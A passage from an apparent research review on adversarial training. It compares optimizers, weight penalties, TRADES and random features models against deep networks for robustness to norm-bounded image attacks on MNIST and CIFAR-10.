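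These results describe the end of training, which can take a very large number of steps to approach. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) proves that gradient descent on the attacked logistic loss approaches its limiting direction at a rate of order (log log T)/log T after T steps. Going from a million steps to a trillion reduces this expression only from 0.19 to 0.12.

Tsilivis and colleagues also trained neural networks against ℓ∞ attacks, but compared gradient descent with sign descent. They chose sign descent because it was easier to use than the alternatives. On the digits 2 and 7 from MNIST with a budget of 0.2, a network with one hidden layer was 4.1 points more robust after sign descent than after gradient descent, although both methods fitted all the attacked training images. Sign descent also avoided robust overfitting. With a convolutional network on all ten digits,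 gradient descent did better, and its advantage was largest with few images and large budgets.

The optimizer matters more under attack, as the linear theory predicts, but the theory does not determine which one to choose for a network. For a linear model, sign descent matches ℓ1 attacks, not the ℓ∞ attacks used in these experiments. The architecture can also change which solutions an optimizer favors. Tsilivis and colleagues illustrate this by writing each weight of a linear model as a difference of two squares, u² − v². The model can still represent the same functions, but gradient descent on u and v favors weights with a small ℓ1 norm instead of a small ℓ2 norm.

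Rice and colleagues got mixed results when they compared ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties against ℓ∞ attacks. The ℓ1 penalty gave a lower final robust error, but its best checkpoint had a higher one (48.6% against 46.4%). In a linear model, the weights are the gradient of the output with respect to the input, so penalizing their dual norm (ℓ1 for ℓ∞ attacks) directly limits how much an attack can change the output. In a deep network, this gradient depends on all the layers together, so a small ℓ1 norm of the weights does not guarantee a small gradient.

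TRADES is closer to a matched penalty because it penalizes how much an attack can change the prediction, which in a linear model depends on the dual norm. Wu and colleagues' finding that wide networks need a larger β therefore fits the linear theory. But they did not test whether the matching matters, which would require comparing TRADES with a penalty built for a different attack norm.

### What random features leave out

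Random features models share several properties with deep networks, including double descent in width and the need for a suitable penalty in large models. But as an unpenalized random features model grows, it becomes perfectly stable and loses all its accuracy, while the wider networks studied by Wu and colleagues became more accurate and less stable.

Deep networks also do not lose all their robustness at comparable sizes. The type of network that Rice and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 has about 36 million parameters, or 700 per training image, and theirs still classified almost half of the attacked test images correctly at the end of training. By contrast, an unpenalized random features model with 100 parameters per sample can already be less robust than a model that ignores its input.

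Learned features are a likely reason for the difference. A deep network can use its nonlinear features to recognize objects, whereas the random features model's nonlinear features only help it memorize the training data. But the two settings also differ in data, architecture and loss. The two-layer network of Vilucchio and colleagues learned its features, but from clean data. A more controlled experiment would be to adversarially train the same network at several widths, once with all layers trainable and once with the early layers frozen at their random initial values.
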